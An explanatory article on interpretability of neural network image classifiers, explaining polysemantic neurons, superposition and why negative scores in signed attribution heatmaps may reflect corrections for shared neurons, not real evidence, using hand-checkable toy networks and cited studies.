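# Polysemantic neurons and negative evidence in the heatmaps of neural network classifiers

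## Neurons with several meanings and heatmaps with two signs

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a photograph a label from a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "minivan". To find out why it picked that label, people often lay a heatmap over the photograph, with scores that show how much each region contributed to the decision. Some heatmaps have two signs, marking both the regions that raised the score of a class and the regions that lowered it, so the mirror on a car door may come out as evidence against "goldfinch". Single neurons in these networks often respond to several unrelated things, and the network may need negative weights just to keep those things apart. The negative score on the mirror therefore may not reflect a rule that things with mirrors aren't birds.

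### From pixels to logits

The photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Layer after layer of neurons then transforms them. A neuron multiplies each output *q* of the layer before it by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias, *b*), and passes the sum through an activation function. In most of the networks discussed here that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero:

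*a* = max(0, *w*₁*q*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*q*ₙ + *b*)

The result *a* is the neuron's activation. A sum of 0.8 gives an activation of 0.8, and a sum of −0.3 gives an activation of 0. The neuron fires when its activation is above zero.

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues set out to read algorithms directly from the weights of a vision network. They describe a positive weight as exciting the later neuron and a negative weight as inhibiting it. Because of the ReLU, a strongly inhibited neuron outputs zero, never a negative number. A neuron can therefore reduce a later neuron's sum only through a negative weight.

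Most of the examples below come from convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of the image. The resulting grid of activations is called a channel, and researchers usually count one channel as one neuron. The final layer has one output per class, called a logit, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations. This layer has no ReLU, so logits can be negative. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

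### One neuron, unrelated concepts

A neural network classifier would be easy to interpret if every neuron stood for one concept, a visual pattern that a person can name. Some neurons come close, such as channel 1721 in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025). The image patches that activate it most strongly are all dog faces. The patches for channel 1680 in the same layer fall into two visually distinct groups of roughly equal size.

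A neuron that responds to two or more unrelated concepts is polysemantic. The best-known case is neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, which fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues argue that the neuron responds to these as separate concepts, not to some subtle property that cats and cars share. They used feature visualization, which adjusts an artificial image until the neuron fires as strongly as possible, and the resulting images showed recognisable eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

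Researchers have found many more polysemantic neurons. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, show another InceptionV1 neuron, which responds to dog noses and metal poles ("and maybe boats"). *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron for lipstick and wild boars in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Newer networks have such neurons too. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, give the example of a neuron in DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model, that responds to dogs, violins and oceans.

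A neuron can respond to several classes without being polysemantic. One that fires for twenty breeds of dog, for example, may detect a single concept that the breeds share. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, therefore examined which channels in the preceding layer drive a neuron for each class. Channel 1660 of ResNet-50 matters for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", but the average patterns of contribution from the preceding layer differ considerably between the two, with a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 would mean identical patterns. This is better evidence of polysemanticity than strongly activating pictures, because people easily find themes in such pictures. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that random mixtures of neurons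 yield coherent-looking top examples about as often as real neurons do.

Suppose a neuron fires for beaks and for car mirrors, a pair that Hesse and colleagues mention as a hypothetical example. Let its weighted sum be the strength of the beak signal plus the strength of the mirror signal, with no bias. A clear beak gives an activation of 1, and so does a clear mirror. The next layer receives the same number in both cases, so this neuron's output alone doesn't show which of the two was in the photograph.

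### Why such neurons form

The explanation that has drawn the most attention is superposition, in which the layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A layer's activations are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Each concept has a direction in that space, and an image containing several concepts produces roughly the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly the concept is present. A space with *m* dimensions can have at most *m* directions at right angles to one another, so if there are more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap. Some neuron must also respond to more than one concept, because there are fewer neurons than concepts.

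Overlap has a price. To read off how strongly concept *i* is present, a later neuron can take the inner product of the activations *h* with the concept's direction *u*ᵢ. If all directions have length 1 and *f*ᵢ is the true strength, the result is

⟨*u*ᵢ, *h*⟩ = *f*ᵢ + Σ ⟨*u*ᵢ, *u*ⱼ⟩ *f*ⱼ, summed over all other concepts *j*

The sum on the right is interference, the unwanted signal that the other concepts add to this readout because their directions are not at right angles to *u*ᵢ.

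Shi and colleagues consider three concepts, say beak, mirror and clock face, represented in two dimensions by directions 120 degrees apart, so every pair has an inner product of −½. If only a beak is present, at strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which leaves exactly the right answer. If a beak and a mirror appear together, the readout for each is only ½. If all three appear at equal strength, the directions cancel, the activations are zero, and no later layer can distinguish this image from an empty one.

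This arrangement therefore helps the network only if the concepts are sparse, meaning each is absent from most images. Two unrelated concepts that each appear in 1 percent of photographs will appear together in about one photograph in ten thousand. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect by training tiny networks to represent five artificial concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

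These are toy models, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how far they generalise to real networks. Olah and colleagues found suggestive evidence in a real network, InceptionV1. One of its neurons detects cars, with car windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. Although the next layer receives this clean car signal, it has no such neuron and spreads the signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This is what one would expect if neurons were scarce and cars and dogs seldom appeared in the same picture.

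Polysemantic neurons can also form when concept directions don't overlap. If the beak and mirror directions are at right angles to each other but both turned 45 degrees away from the neurons, a beak gives the two neurons the values 0.71 and 0.71, and a mirror gives them 0.71 and −0.71. Both neurons respond to both concepts, yet the concepts don't interfere. A later neuron can detect the mirror by adding 0.71 times the first value and subtracting 0.71 times the second, which gives 1 for a mirror and exactly 0 for a beak. The negative weight in this readout only separates the two concepts. This example needs a neuron that can go below zero, and a ReLU would cut the −0.71 off. Elhage and colleagues therefore expect concepts to line up with neurons more readily in layers with a function like ReLU than in layers without one. They describe this as an incentive, not a guarantee, and Hesse and colleagues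 list misaligned directions alongside superposition as a possible cause of polysemantic neurons in convolutional networks.

Neurons can also acquire several meanings by chance. Before training, the weights are random, so one neuron will happen to respond slightly more than the others to beaks, and the same neuron may also respond most to mirrors. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed with theory and experiments that training can then strengthen this accidental overlap when something pushes each concept towards a single neuron, such as a penalty that favours few active neurons or noise in the activations. This can happen even when there are more neurons than concepts. If each of 1,000 concepts initially activates a random one of 2,000 neurons most strongly, about 250 pairs of concepts will share a neuron. Some of these pairs, though not necessarily all, can survive training.

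Polysemanticity and superposition are different, though writers often conflate them. Polysemanticity concerns what makes a neuron fire, while superposition concerns how many concepts a layer holds and the angles between their directions. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but finding one does not establish superposition, since a rotation or an accident of training could also have produced it. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

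### Shares of a score

An attribution score is the number that an explanation method assigns to a pixel, a region or a neuron for its share in a chosen output, the target score. The simplest case is a model that consists of a single weighted sum:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here each term *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ is the share of input *i*. For example, if *y* = 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.5*x*₃ and the inputs are 1, 0.5 and 0.8, the shares are 2, 0.5 and −1.2, and the score is 1.3. The third input lowers the score by 1.2. Its weight of −1.5 is the same for every case, but its share of −1.2 is specific to this one. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) distinguishes the two as global and local attribution. A heatmap of a single decision shows local attribution.

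Shares that add up to the target score have the property of completeness, which is also called "conservative" or "summation-to-delta", as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes. Many methods satisfy a version in which the shares add up to the difference between the image's score and the score of a baseline, such as a black image. The choice of baseline can change a share's sign. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) gives the share in a linear model as the weight times the input's distance from a reference point. Moving the reference for the third input above from 0 to 1 changes its share from −1.2 to −1.5 × (0.8 − 1) = +0.3, even though the model and the input stay the same.

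In a signed heatmap, red usually marks positive contributions and blue negative ones, with stronger colour for larger amounts. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) gives examples from a linear classifier of handwritten digits. For an image of a 3, nearly all the digit's pixels are red in the map for class "3". For an image of a 6, most are blue in the map for class "1", because there is ink where the weights for "1" are negative. Each colour therefore describes a region's contribution to a particular class. Some heatmap methods, however, return no negative scores, and *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) reports two that returned none even on a test problem with known negative contributions.

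Deep networks are harder to interpret. For any one image, a ReLU network still computes a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that depend on the image, but its biases add an amount that can't be attributed to any pixel. Grabska-Barwińska gave ResNet-50 a photograph of a gazelle. The gazelle logit was 18.3, but at many layers the activations' shares of the logit summed to a negative number, and large parts of the maps turned blue. After Grabska-Barwińska removed the biases and retrained the network, the shares at every layer summed to the new logit, 20.2, and matched the gazelle's position more closely.

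Grabska-Barwińska's suggested explanation is that biases let a network carry a signal in inverted form. Suppose a neuron computes *h* = max(0, 5 − *x*) and the next layer computes *y* = 5 − *h*. For *x* = 2, *h* is 3 and *y* is 2, so the two steps together copy the input. But *h* contributes −3 to the output and the bias contributes +5, so a heatmap drawn at that layer would show blue where the image contained no negative evidence.

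In a photograph of a car, the heatmap for "goldfinch" might mark the door mirror in blue, as evidence against the class. Training may have produced a penalty on mirrors because goldfinches and cars seldom appear together. Or the mirror may have activated a neuron that responds to both mirrors and beaks, which raised the goldfinch logit, and a negative weight elsewhere offset the excess. The mirror is blue in both cases, so the colour doesn't show which of these happened.

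## How a shared neuron produces negative scores, step by step

A made-up network, small enough to check by hand, shows how a shared neuron can turn a region blue. Its weights are not trained but are round numbers chosen to keep the sums short. It contains the neuron for beaks and car mirrors, now called *p*, and a neuron *q* that fires only for mirrors. As before, a clear beak or a clear mirror adds 1 to *p*, and the mirror also adds 1 to *q*. No sum drops below zero, so the ReLU changes nothing.

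Both neurons are in the last hidden layer, where polysemantic neurons are fairly common. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) inspected a random sample of 128 neurons from the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They judged that 31 percent of these neurons fired for at least some unrelated concepts.

### Undoing what the shared neuron wrongly adds

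The logit for the class "bird" is

*bird* = 2*p* − 3*q*

The positive weight on *p* makes sense because birds have beaks. But a mirror activates *p* as much as a beak does, so with 2*p* alone, a photo of a car door would get a bird logit of 2, the same as a photo of a beak. Neuron *q* can offset that 2 because it fires for mirrors and never for beaks. Its weight of −3 brings the car door's logit to 2 − 3 = −1.

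Now take a photo of a bird perched on a car mirror. The beak and the mirror each add 1 to *p*, so *p* = 2, and the mirror makes *q* = 1:

*bird* = 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 1

Neuron *p* contributes +4 to the logit and neuron *q* contributes −3. Each region's score is the sum of its contributions through these neurons. The beak contributes +2, all of it through *p*. The mirror contributes +2 through *p* and −3 through *q*, for a total of −1. The two scores add up to the logit, 2 − 1 = 1, so the attribution is complete. The heatmap shows the beak in red and the mirror in blue.

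The blue is accurate about the mirror's effect on the logit. Without the mirror, *p* falls to 1, *q* falls to 0, and the logit rises from 1 to 2. Without the beak, *p* and *q* are both 1 and the logit falls to −1. In each case the logit changes by exactly the region's score.

In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) computed shares in trained networks by multiplying each activation by the slope of the output with respect to it. For *p* above, the slope is 2 and the activation is 2, which gives the same +4. They did this for 20 random classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. At most layers, the sum of the shares followed the logit almost perfectly from image to image, but the match broke down at the pixels.

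The weight on *q* is negative to cancel what *p* wrongly adds, but the blue doesn't show this. If the weight were −2 instead of −3, the mirror would contribute +2 through *p* and −2 through *q*, and the heatmap would leave it blank despite these two sizeable contributions. With a weight of −1, the mirror would score +1 and appear red, as evidence for a bird. In general, a weight of −*w* gives the mirror a score of 2 − *w*. Neuron *q* corrects for *p* in all these cases, and the mirror is red, blank or blue depending only on whether the correction is too small, exact or too large.

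An exact fit would be the cleanest solution, so why might a network overshoot? Part of the answer is that errors above zero usually cost more than errors below it. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a ReLU follows each readout. When concept *i* is present at full strength and concept *j* is absent, the false reading of *j* costs an amount proportional to

max(0, ⟨*u*ᵢ, *u*ⱼ⟩ + *b*ⱼ)²

With no bias, an overlap of +½ adds ¼ to the loss, while an overlap of −½ adds nothing. One of their small trained networks contained a pair of neurons much like *p* and *q*. The second neuron inhibits an output that the first would wrongly raise, which replaces a positive error with a negative one that adds less to the loss.

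Logits have no ReLU after them, but the softmax has a similar, milder effect. If a photo of a car has a "car" logit of 5 and "bird" is the only other class, an uncorrected bird logit of 2 gives "bird" a probability of about 5 percent. The exact correction lowers that to 0.7 percent, and overshooting lowers it to 0.2 percent, so overshooting is slightly better than fitting exactly on car photos. It is worse only on photos that contain both a bird and a mirror, which are rare.

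The −3 may also include real evidence against a bird. Perhaps birds are rarer where there are mirrors, and training has included that in the weight as well. Then −2 would be correction and −1 would be evidence. The network stores only the total, so the weight alone doesn't show how it is split.

### Penalising the wrong concept

The second route needs no correction at all. Let *c* be a neuron that detects cats, and let the logit for "cat" be

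*cat* = 3*c* − 1.5*p*

The weight on *p* is again sensible. An animal with a beak is not a cat, so a beak should lower the cat logit. Now take a photo of a cat sitting beside a car, with no bird anywhere. The cat gives *c* = 1 and the mirror gives *p* = 1:

*cat* = 3 × 1 − 1.5 × 1 = 1.5

The cat scores +3 and the mirror scores −1.5. Without the mirror the logit would be 3.

If a cat is as likely to appear beside a car as anywhere else, a car's mirror is not evidence for or against a cat. The network still penalizes the mirror because the mirror activates the same neuron as a beak, and the network has correctly learned that a beak is evidence against a cat.

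There is a simple cure. Neuron *q* also fires in this photo, but the cat logit ignores it. Give it a weight of +1.5:

*cat* = 3*c* − 1.5*p* + 1.5*q*

A beak still lowers the cat logit by 1.5, while a mirror now contributes −1.5 + 1.5 = 0. This correction is the one from the bird logit with its signs reversed. The mirror is blue in the bird logit because the network's correction overshoots, and in the cat logit because the correction is missing.

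### Why training leaves the error alone

Training changes the weights so as to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are, averaged over all the training photos. Elhage and colleagues split this average according to how many concepts are present at once. For two independent concepts, each absent with probability *S*, the split is

*L* = *S*² *L*₀ + *S*(1 − *S*) *L*₁ + (1 − *S*)² *L*₂

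Here *L*₀ is the loss when neither concept is present, *L*₁ is the sum of the losses when each concept appears alone, and *L*₂ is the loss when both are present. If cats and mirrors each appear in 1 percent of photos, *S* is 0.99 and the three factors are 0.9801, 0.0099 and 0.0001. A mistake that raises the loss only when a cat and a mirror share a photo contributes only to *L*₂, so it has 1/99 of the weight it would have if one of the two were enough to cause it.

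To measure the error, we can treat the cat logit *z* as the answer to a yes-or-no question, where the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Suppose beaks also appear in 1 percent of photos.

- In a photo with a beak and no cat, the penalty moves the cat logit from 0 to −1.5. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20, a gain of 0.49. About one photo in a hundred is like this, so the average gain is roughly 0.005.
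- In a photo with a cat and a mirror, the penalty moves the cat logit from 3 to 1.5. The loss rises from 0.05 to 0.20, a cost of 0.15. One photo in ten thousand is like this, so the average cost is about 0.000015.

The penalty on *p* therefore reduces the loss about 300 times as much as the mistake about mirrors increases it. Training will keep the penalty, and adding the +1.5 on *q* to make it precise would reduce the loss very little.

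The other photos with mirrors don't correct the penalty either. For every photo with a mirror and a cat, there are 99 with a mirror and no cat, and in those the mirror is right to lower the cat logit. In this made-up network, doing so noticeably reduces the loss. A real network would learn a bias that keeps the cat logit low by default, so the mirror's effect on the loss would be almost zero, but these photos still wouldn't lead training to remove the penalty. More photos of cats near cars, or a much longer training run, might.

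Some work on trained models fits this account. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied connections that exist only because concepts share space and do nothing to reduce the loss. In one of their tiny networks, the concepts came in two sets of a hundred, and concepts from different sets never appeared together. The connections between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. This is what we would expect if a negative connection between concepts that never appear together does not increase the loss. They describe the note as very preliminary, and the network is a toy model.

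Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a comparable leftover in a model trained on real text. They measured how removing each connection changes the training loss. The strongest direct connection from the word fragment "IN" raises the score of "utions" as the next fragment, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection can only do harm. It survives because other parts of the model nearly always keep "utions" from becoming a likely continuation, and the harm seldom reaches the output. This is a language model, and the error raises a score instead of lowering one, so the example supports the argument about training more than the argument about heatmaps. One warning does carry over. They found both helpful and harmful connections at every size, so a large weight doesn't prove that the connection is useful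 to the network.

Such errors rarely cause wrong predictions, but they often appear in heatmaps as blue patches. This is because people also draw heatmaps for classes that aren't in the photo, to find out why the network rejected them. On any ordinary photo of a car, the mirror scores −1 for "bird" and −1.5 for "cat".

### Ordinary negative evidence

Negative scores don't need a shared neuron. Replace *p* in the cat logit with a neuron *b* that fires for beaks and for nothing else:

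*cat* = 3*c* − 1.5*b*

In a photo of a cat watching a parrot, *c* = 1 and *b* = 1. The logit is 1.5 and the beak scores −1.5. This time the usual reading of the blue patch is correct, because the network has detected a beak, which counts against "cat".

Inhibition of this kind is useful and common in neural networks. Olah and colleagues describe neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves in one orientation and are inhibited by curves in the opposite orientation. The same network has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and each pathway inhibits the other. In both cases, the inhibition helps the network distinguish things that are easy to confuse.

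Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes a concept's absence if the concept's presence lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs a negative weight from the concept and a source of positive signal, which can be another concept or the bias. In the cat logit, *c* supplies the positive signal and *b* the negative weight, so the logit is highest when the image shows a cat and no beak. Their real examples mostly involve closely related classes. One channel of ResNet-50 fires for parts of Border Collies and is inhibited by parts of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. A Border Collie with its snout half hidden is then easier to recognise, because nothing in the photo looks like a Leonberger.

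These examples suggest a rule of thumb that a blue patch is credible if it shows part of a plausible rival class, which a Leonberger's snout does and a car mirror doesn't. The rule is reasonable but can fail. However odd the mirror looks, it is ordinary evidence if the network has learned to lower the "goldfinch" score when it detects one.

Inhibition can also be uninformative without the unrelated meanings that make *p* a problem. Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether an image contains a green pixel. Images of both classes had between 8 and 12 pixels of other colours, so those pixels did not indicate the class, yet they lowered the score for "contains green". The network had learned to use them as its source of positive signal for the opposite class, and the weights into the two outputs were near mirror images of each other.

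### Three blue patches

The made-up network now has three photos with a blue patch in each:

| Where the score comes from | Photo and class | Blue region | Path to the logit | Score | Logit with the region | Logit without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of a shared neuron | Bird on a car mirror, "bird" | Mirror | +2 through *p*, −3 through *q* | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Penalty through the wrong meaning | Cat beside a car, "cat" | Mirror | −1.5 through *p* | −1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
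| Ordinary negative evidence | Cat watching a parrot, "cat" | Beak | −1.5 through *b* | −1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

A heatmap shows each region's score but not the path through the network that produced it. In all three photos, the animal the class refers to is red and something next to it is blue. The patch for the correction is slightly paler only because of the weights in this example, and a weight of −3.5 on *q* would bring its score to −1.5 as well.

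The obvious check is to remove the blue region and see whether the logit rises. It rises in all three cases, so by the definition in *What is Missing?*, the bird logit encodes the absence of mirrors, and the cat logit encodes the absence of mirrors in one photo and of beaks in the other. Even a perfect removal shows only that the region lowers the score, so the check cannot distinguish the three cases. It is still worth doing, because attribution methods are noisy and a negative score may not reflect a real effect. It is harder with a photograph than with a formula, because whatever fills the gap where the mirror was may introduce other concepts.

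Looking at the neurons as well as the regions is of limited help in telling justified negative scores from unjustified ones. Suppose the original network, which includes *p*, processes the photo of the cat watching the parrot. The beak sets *p* to 1 and scores −1.5, for a good reason. The mirror beside the other cat also sets *p* to 1 and scores −1.5, but for no good reason. The neuron, its activation, its weight and its score are the same in both photos.

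Hamblin and colleagues draw maps that can separate some of these cases, because they keep positive and negative contributions apart when both fall on the same spot. Regions that only excite the output are red, regions that only inhibit it are blue, and regions that do both are green. The mirror under the bird would be green, because it contributes +2 and −3. If the weight on *q* were −2, the two contributions would cancel and an ordinary heatmap would show nothing there, but the mirror would still be green on this map. The parrot's beak and the mirror beside the cat would both still be blue.

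Green doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic, either. Hamblin and colleagues begin by asking how a network keeps a duck's bill from activating its "banana" neuron. Suppose one neuron detects yellow curved shapes and adds 2 to the "banana" score, and another detects bills and subtracts 3. A duck's bill activates both, so it contributes +2 and −3 at the same spot, as the mirror did under the bird. Yet each neuron detects only one feature, and the bill is a good reason to reject "banana".

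The cases in these examples are easy to tell apart because we know what *p*, *q* and *b* respond to. Hamblin and colleagues point out that researchers have no such reference for full-scale image classifiers. They are still trying to find out how these networks compute each neuron from the earlier ones, so they have no independent way to check which inhibition is useful and which is a by-product of superposition.

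## Evidence that overlapping concepts make networks inhibit

Nobody appears to have measured how much of the negative evidence in trained classifiers' heatmaps comes from polysemantic neurons, so support for the link comes from toy networks and indirect signs in trained ones. Hesse and colleagues come closest. For nearly every channel in the last layer of two convolutional networks, they found image patches that inhibit it, but for simplicity they assumed that each concept lines up with one neuron. They argue that polysemantic channels would only lengthen the list of concepts that a channel encodes. That is enough for their question of whether channels encode absences at all, but it leaves open how many of those concepts inhibit a channel for a good reason. For their illustrations, they took the eight patches that lowered a channel most and hand-picked three that showed a single concept,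 which they warn may make the channels look cleaner than they are.

### Sharing neurons in a toy network

The pair of toy neurons that behaves like *p* and *q* comes from a network that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values. Its inputs are numbers between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and for each input it should output the size without the sign. A ReLU network can do this exactly with two hidden neurons per input, since

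|*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)

With three inputs and six hidden neurons, the network learned to use two neurons for each input, one that fires when the input is positive and one that fires when it is negative. Elhage and colleagues also tried 100 inputs with only 40 hidden neurons. Even when each input was zero 70 percent of the time, every neuron still responded to a single input, which left at least 60 inputs without a neuron. As zeros became more common, neurons began to respond to several inputs. When each input was nonzero only once in a thousand examples, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

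In a network with milder sharing they could work out what most of the weights do. Most neurons compute absolute values in the ordinary way, but two pairs do something else. One neuron in each pair responds to two inputs with very unequal weights, which Elhage and colleagues call asymmetric superposition. With the example weights they give, it computes

*h* = max(0, 2*x*₁ − ½*x*₂)

and the network adds ½*h* to the first output and 2*h* to the second. If only *x*₁ is active, at 1, then *h* is 2. The first output receives 1, which is correct, but the second receives 4 when it should be 0. If only *x*₂ is active, at −1, then *h* is ½. The second output receives 1, again correct, and the first receives just ¼. The unequal weights push nearly all the interference in one direction, from the first input to the second output.

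The other neuron in the pair removes the unwanted 4 from the second output. It fires when *x*₁ is positive, and its weight on that output is strongly negative. If it subtracts 5, the sum is 4 − 5 = −1, which the ReLU on the output turns into 0, the right answer. Subtracting any amount of 4 or more gives the same result. The table compares this arrangement with simpler ones. The equal case has weights of 1 and −1 into the neuron and 1 and 1 out of it.

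| Weights | Outputs when only *x*₁ = 1 (correct: 1 and 0) | Outputs when only *x*₂ = −1 (correct: 0 and 1) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Equal, with inhibition | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Unequal | 1 and 4 | ¼ and 1 | 16.06 |
| Unequal, with inhibition | 1 and 0 | ¼ and 1 | 0.06 |

Unequal weights work very badly on their own and help only when combined with the inhibition. The arrangement also saves neurons only if the inhibiting neuron has another use, as *q* would in recognising cars. Otherwise, the network could use that neuron to give each input its own.

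The inhibition causes an error when both inputs are active. With *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −1, *h* is 2.5, so the second output's sum is 5 − 5 = 0 when the answer should be 1. The same thing happens with the bird on the car mirror, where a correction that is right for most images suppresses something that is in the image.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) likewise treats positive overlap between concept directions as harmful because it produces spurious activations. A network can also reduce these activations without targeted inhibition. The network in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) handled 100 sparse inputs with shared neurons, and it weakened all its active outputs to about 81 percent of their proper size. This also shrinks the signal that leaks into the inactive outputs, but it adds a small error to the active one.

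Networks do not always need inhibition to correct for overlap. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that overlap can help when concepts tend to occur together. For example, if a beak slightly raised the reading for feathers, that reading would usually be more accurate. Small ReLU networks arranged their concepts this way when they had few hidden dimensions or when training penalised large weights. The argument for inhibition still applies to concepts that seldom occur together, such as beaks and car mirrors. But because overlap can help, overlapping directions alone are poor evidence that a network is correcting for it. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) accordingly measures interference using both the angles between concepts and how they are active together.

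### Excitation and inhibition in one image

Hamblin and colleagues report that a slight majority of the weights in ImageNet classifiers are negative. A ReLU outputs zero whether its sum is −1 or −100, so making a negative sum more negative doesn't change the output. The images that inhibit a neuron most are therefore a poor guide to its function, and people in an experiment found it hard to relate such images to neurons in later layers. A negative weight matters when other inputs excite the neuron and it would fire wrongly without the inhibition. Hamblin and colleagues use the term "maximally tense images" for images that both strongly excite and strongly inhibit a neuron.

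To find them, they collect the slope-times-activation shares of a hidden layer's neurons in an attribution vector. For a target score *f* and a neuron with activation *h*ᵢ, the entry is

*S*ᵢ = (∂*f*/∂*h*ᵢ) × *h*ᵢ

The target score can be a logit or the weighted sum of any later neuron. They then add up the positive and the negative entries separately:

*E*⁺ = Σ max(0, *S*ᵢ) and *E*⁻ = Σ max(0, −*S*ᵢ)

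For the bird on the car mirror, the entries are +4 for *p* and −3 for *q*. So *E*⁺ is 4, *E*⁻ is 3, and the bird logit, *E* = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻, is 1. Both sums are large in a tense image.

The method depends on *E* also following the target score in real networks, where the slopes change from image to image. Hamblin and colleagues tested this in several networks, at every ReLU layer, for 20 random ImageNet classes and every image in the validation set. The correlation between *E* and the logit was close to its maximum through most layers, weaker through the earliest layers, and drastically lower at the pixels. They attribute this drop to a non-linear relationship between pixel brightness and what later layers represent, which makes a linear approximation that works between hidden layers fail at the pixels.

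A high correlation means that *E* rises and falls with the logit from image to image, but it doesn't guarantee completeness, because the two could still differ by a constant or a scale factor. That difference hardly matters for picking out tense images. Batch normalization, a step in many networks that rescales and shifts each channel, is a bigger problem, and the correlation dropped significantly in networks that use it. In ResNet-50, one such network, Grabska-Barwińska found shares that summed to a negative number for a clearly positive logit. Multiplying slope by activation can therefore give usable shares at a hidden layer, where a heatmap is coarse, but the same multiplication at the pixels gives a sharper map whose scores no longer track the logit.

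The main example in Hamblin and colleagues is mixed3b:379, an InceptionV1 neuron that detects curves in one orientation. They computed *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ at the layer just before it for the ImageNet validation images. Curves in the preferred orientation gave a high *E*⁺, and curves in the opposite orientation gave a high *E*⁻. Patches of uniform colour gave values near zero for both. The tense images, which had high values of both, fell into two groups.

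In one group of images, a curve in the preferred orientation excites the neuron at one spot and another curve inhibits it at a different spot. A heatmap shows a red region and a blue region, so these images are easy to understand.

In the other group of images, excitation and inhibition come from the same place. Some channels of the preceding layer that respond to that spot raise the neuron's activation, and others lower it. To find these images, Hamblin and colleagues looked for spots where the positive map and the negative map were both in their top 1 percent. Their maps show the conflict in green but can't be used to explain it, because the excitation and inhibition are at the same pixels.

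They applied feature visualization to the positive and negative entries of the attribution vector separately. Starting from noise or from the photo itself, they adjusted an image until the preceding layer's activations pointed in the direction of the positive entries, then did the same for the negative ones. This yields one picture of what excites the neuron in that photo and one of what inhibits it. They checked 20 random neurons in each of five layers, and the pictures raised and lowered the neurons' activations as intended. For the mirror under "bird", the exciting picture would activate *p*, so it might well show a beak. The photo has only a mirror at that spot, so a beak would be a useful warning sign.

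They also arranged such pictures for thousands of images on a single map, which shows the various ways images excite or inhibit one neuron. Ordinary feature visualization suggests that smooth, low-detail areas inhibit the neuron mixed3b:9. On the map, this inhibition matters where it meets excitation and keeps the neuron's response moderate.

### Shrinking the hidden layer

Hamblin and colleagues tested whether superposition can also produce a large *E*⁻ next to a large *E*⁺, a pattern that has so far looked like a sign of useful inhibition. They used toy networks in which they knew what every output should depend on.

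They returned to absolute values, this time with six inputs. Twelve hidden neurons are enough for an exact solution. They trained networks with 12, 10, 8 and 6 hidden neurons, each size from 1,000 random starting points, and kept the best network of each size so the results don't simply reflect bad luck in training. They then switched on one input at a time and computed *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ for all six outputs.

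With 12 hidden neurons, each input excited its own output and had no attribution to the others. As the hidden layer shrank, inputs came to have large positive and large negative attributions to unrelated outputs. *E*⁺ still exceeded *E*⁻ only for the correct output, so the answers stayed right. But the smaller networks made errors when several inputs were active at once, and the errors grew with the number of active inputs, as the theory of superposition predicts.

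A companion test used a task that needs inhibition even when neurons are plentiful. The exclusive-or of two inputs *a* and *b* is 1 if exactly one of them is on. One way to compute it is

max(0, *a* + *b*) − 2 max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

With one input on, this gives 1 − 0 = 1. With both on, it gives 2 − 2 = 0, so *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ are both 2. Any network needs this inhibition to do the task. Hamblin and colleagues trained networks on six such pairs of inputs. When the hidden layer was large enough, switching on both inputs of a pair excited and inhibited only that pair's output. In smaller networks, unrelated outputs again showed large attributions.

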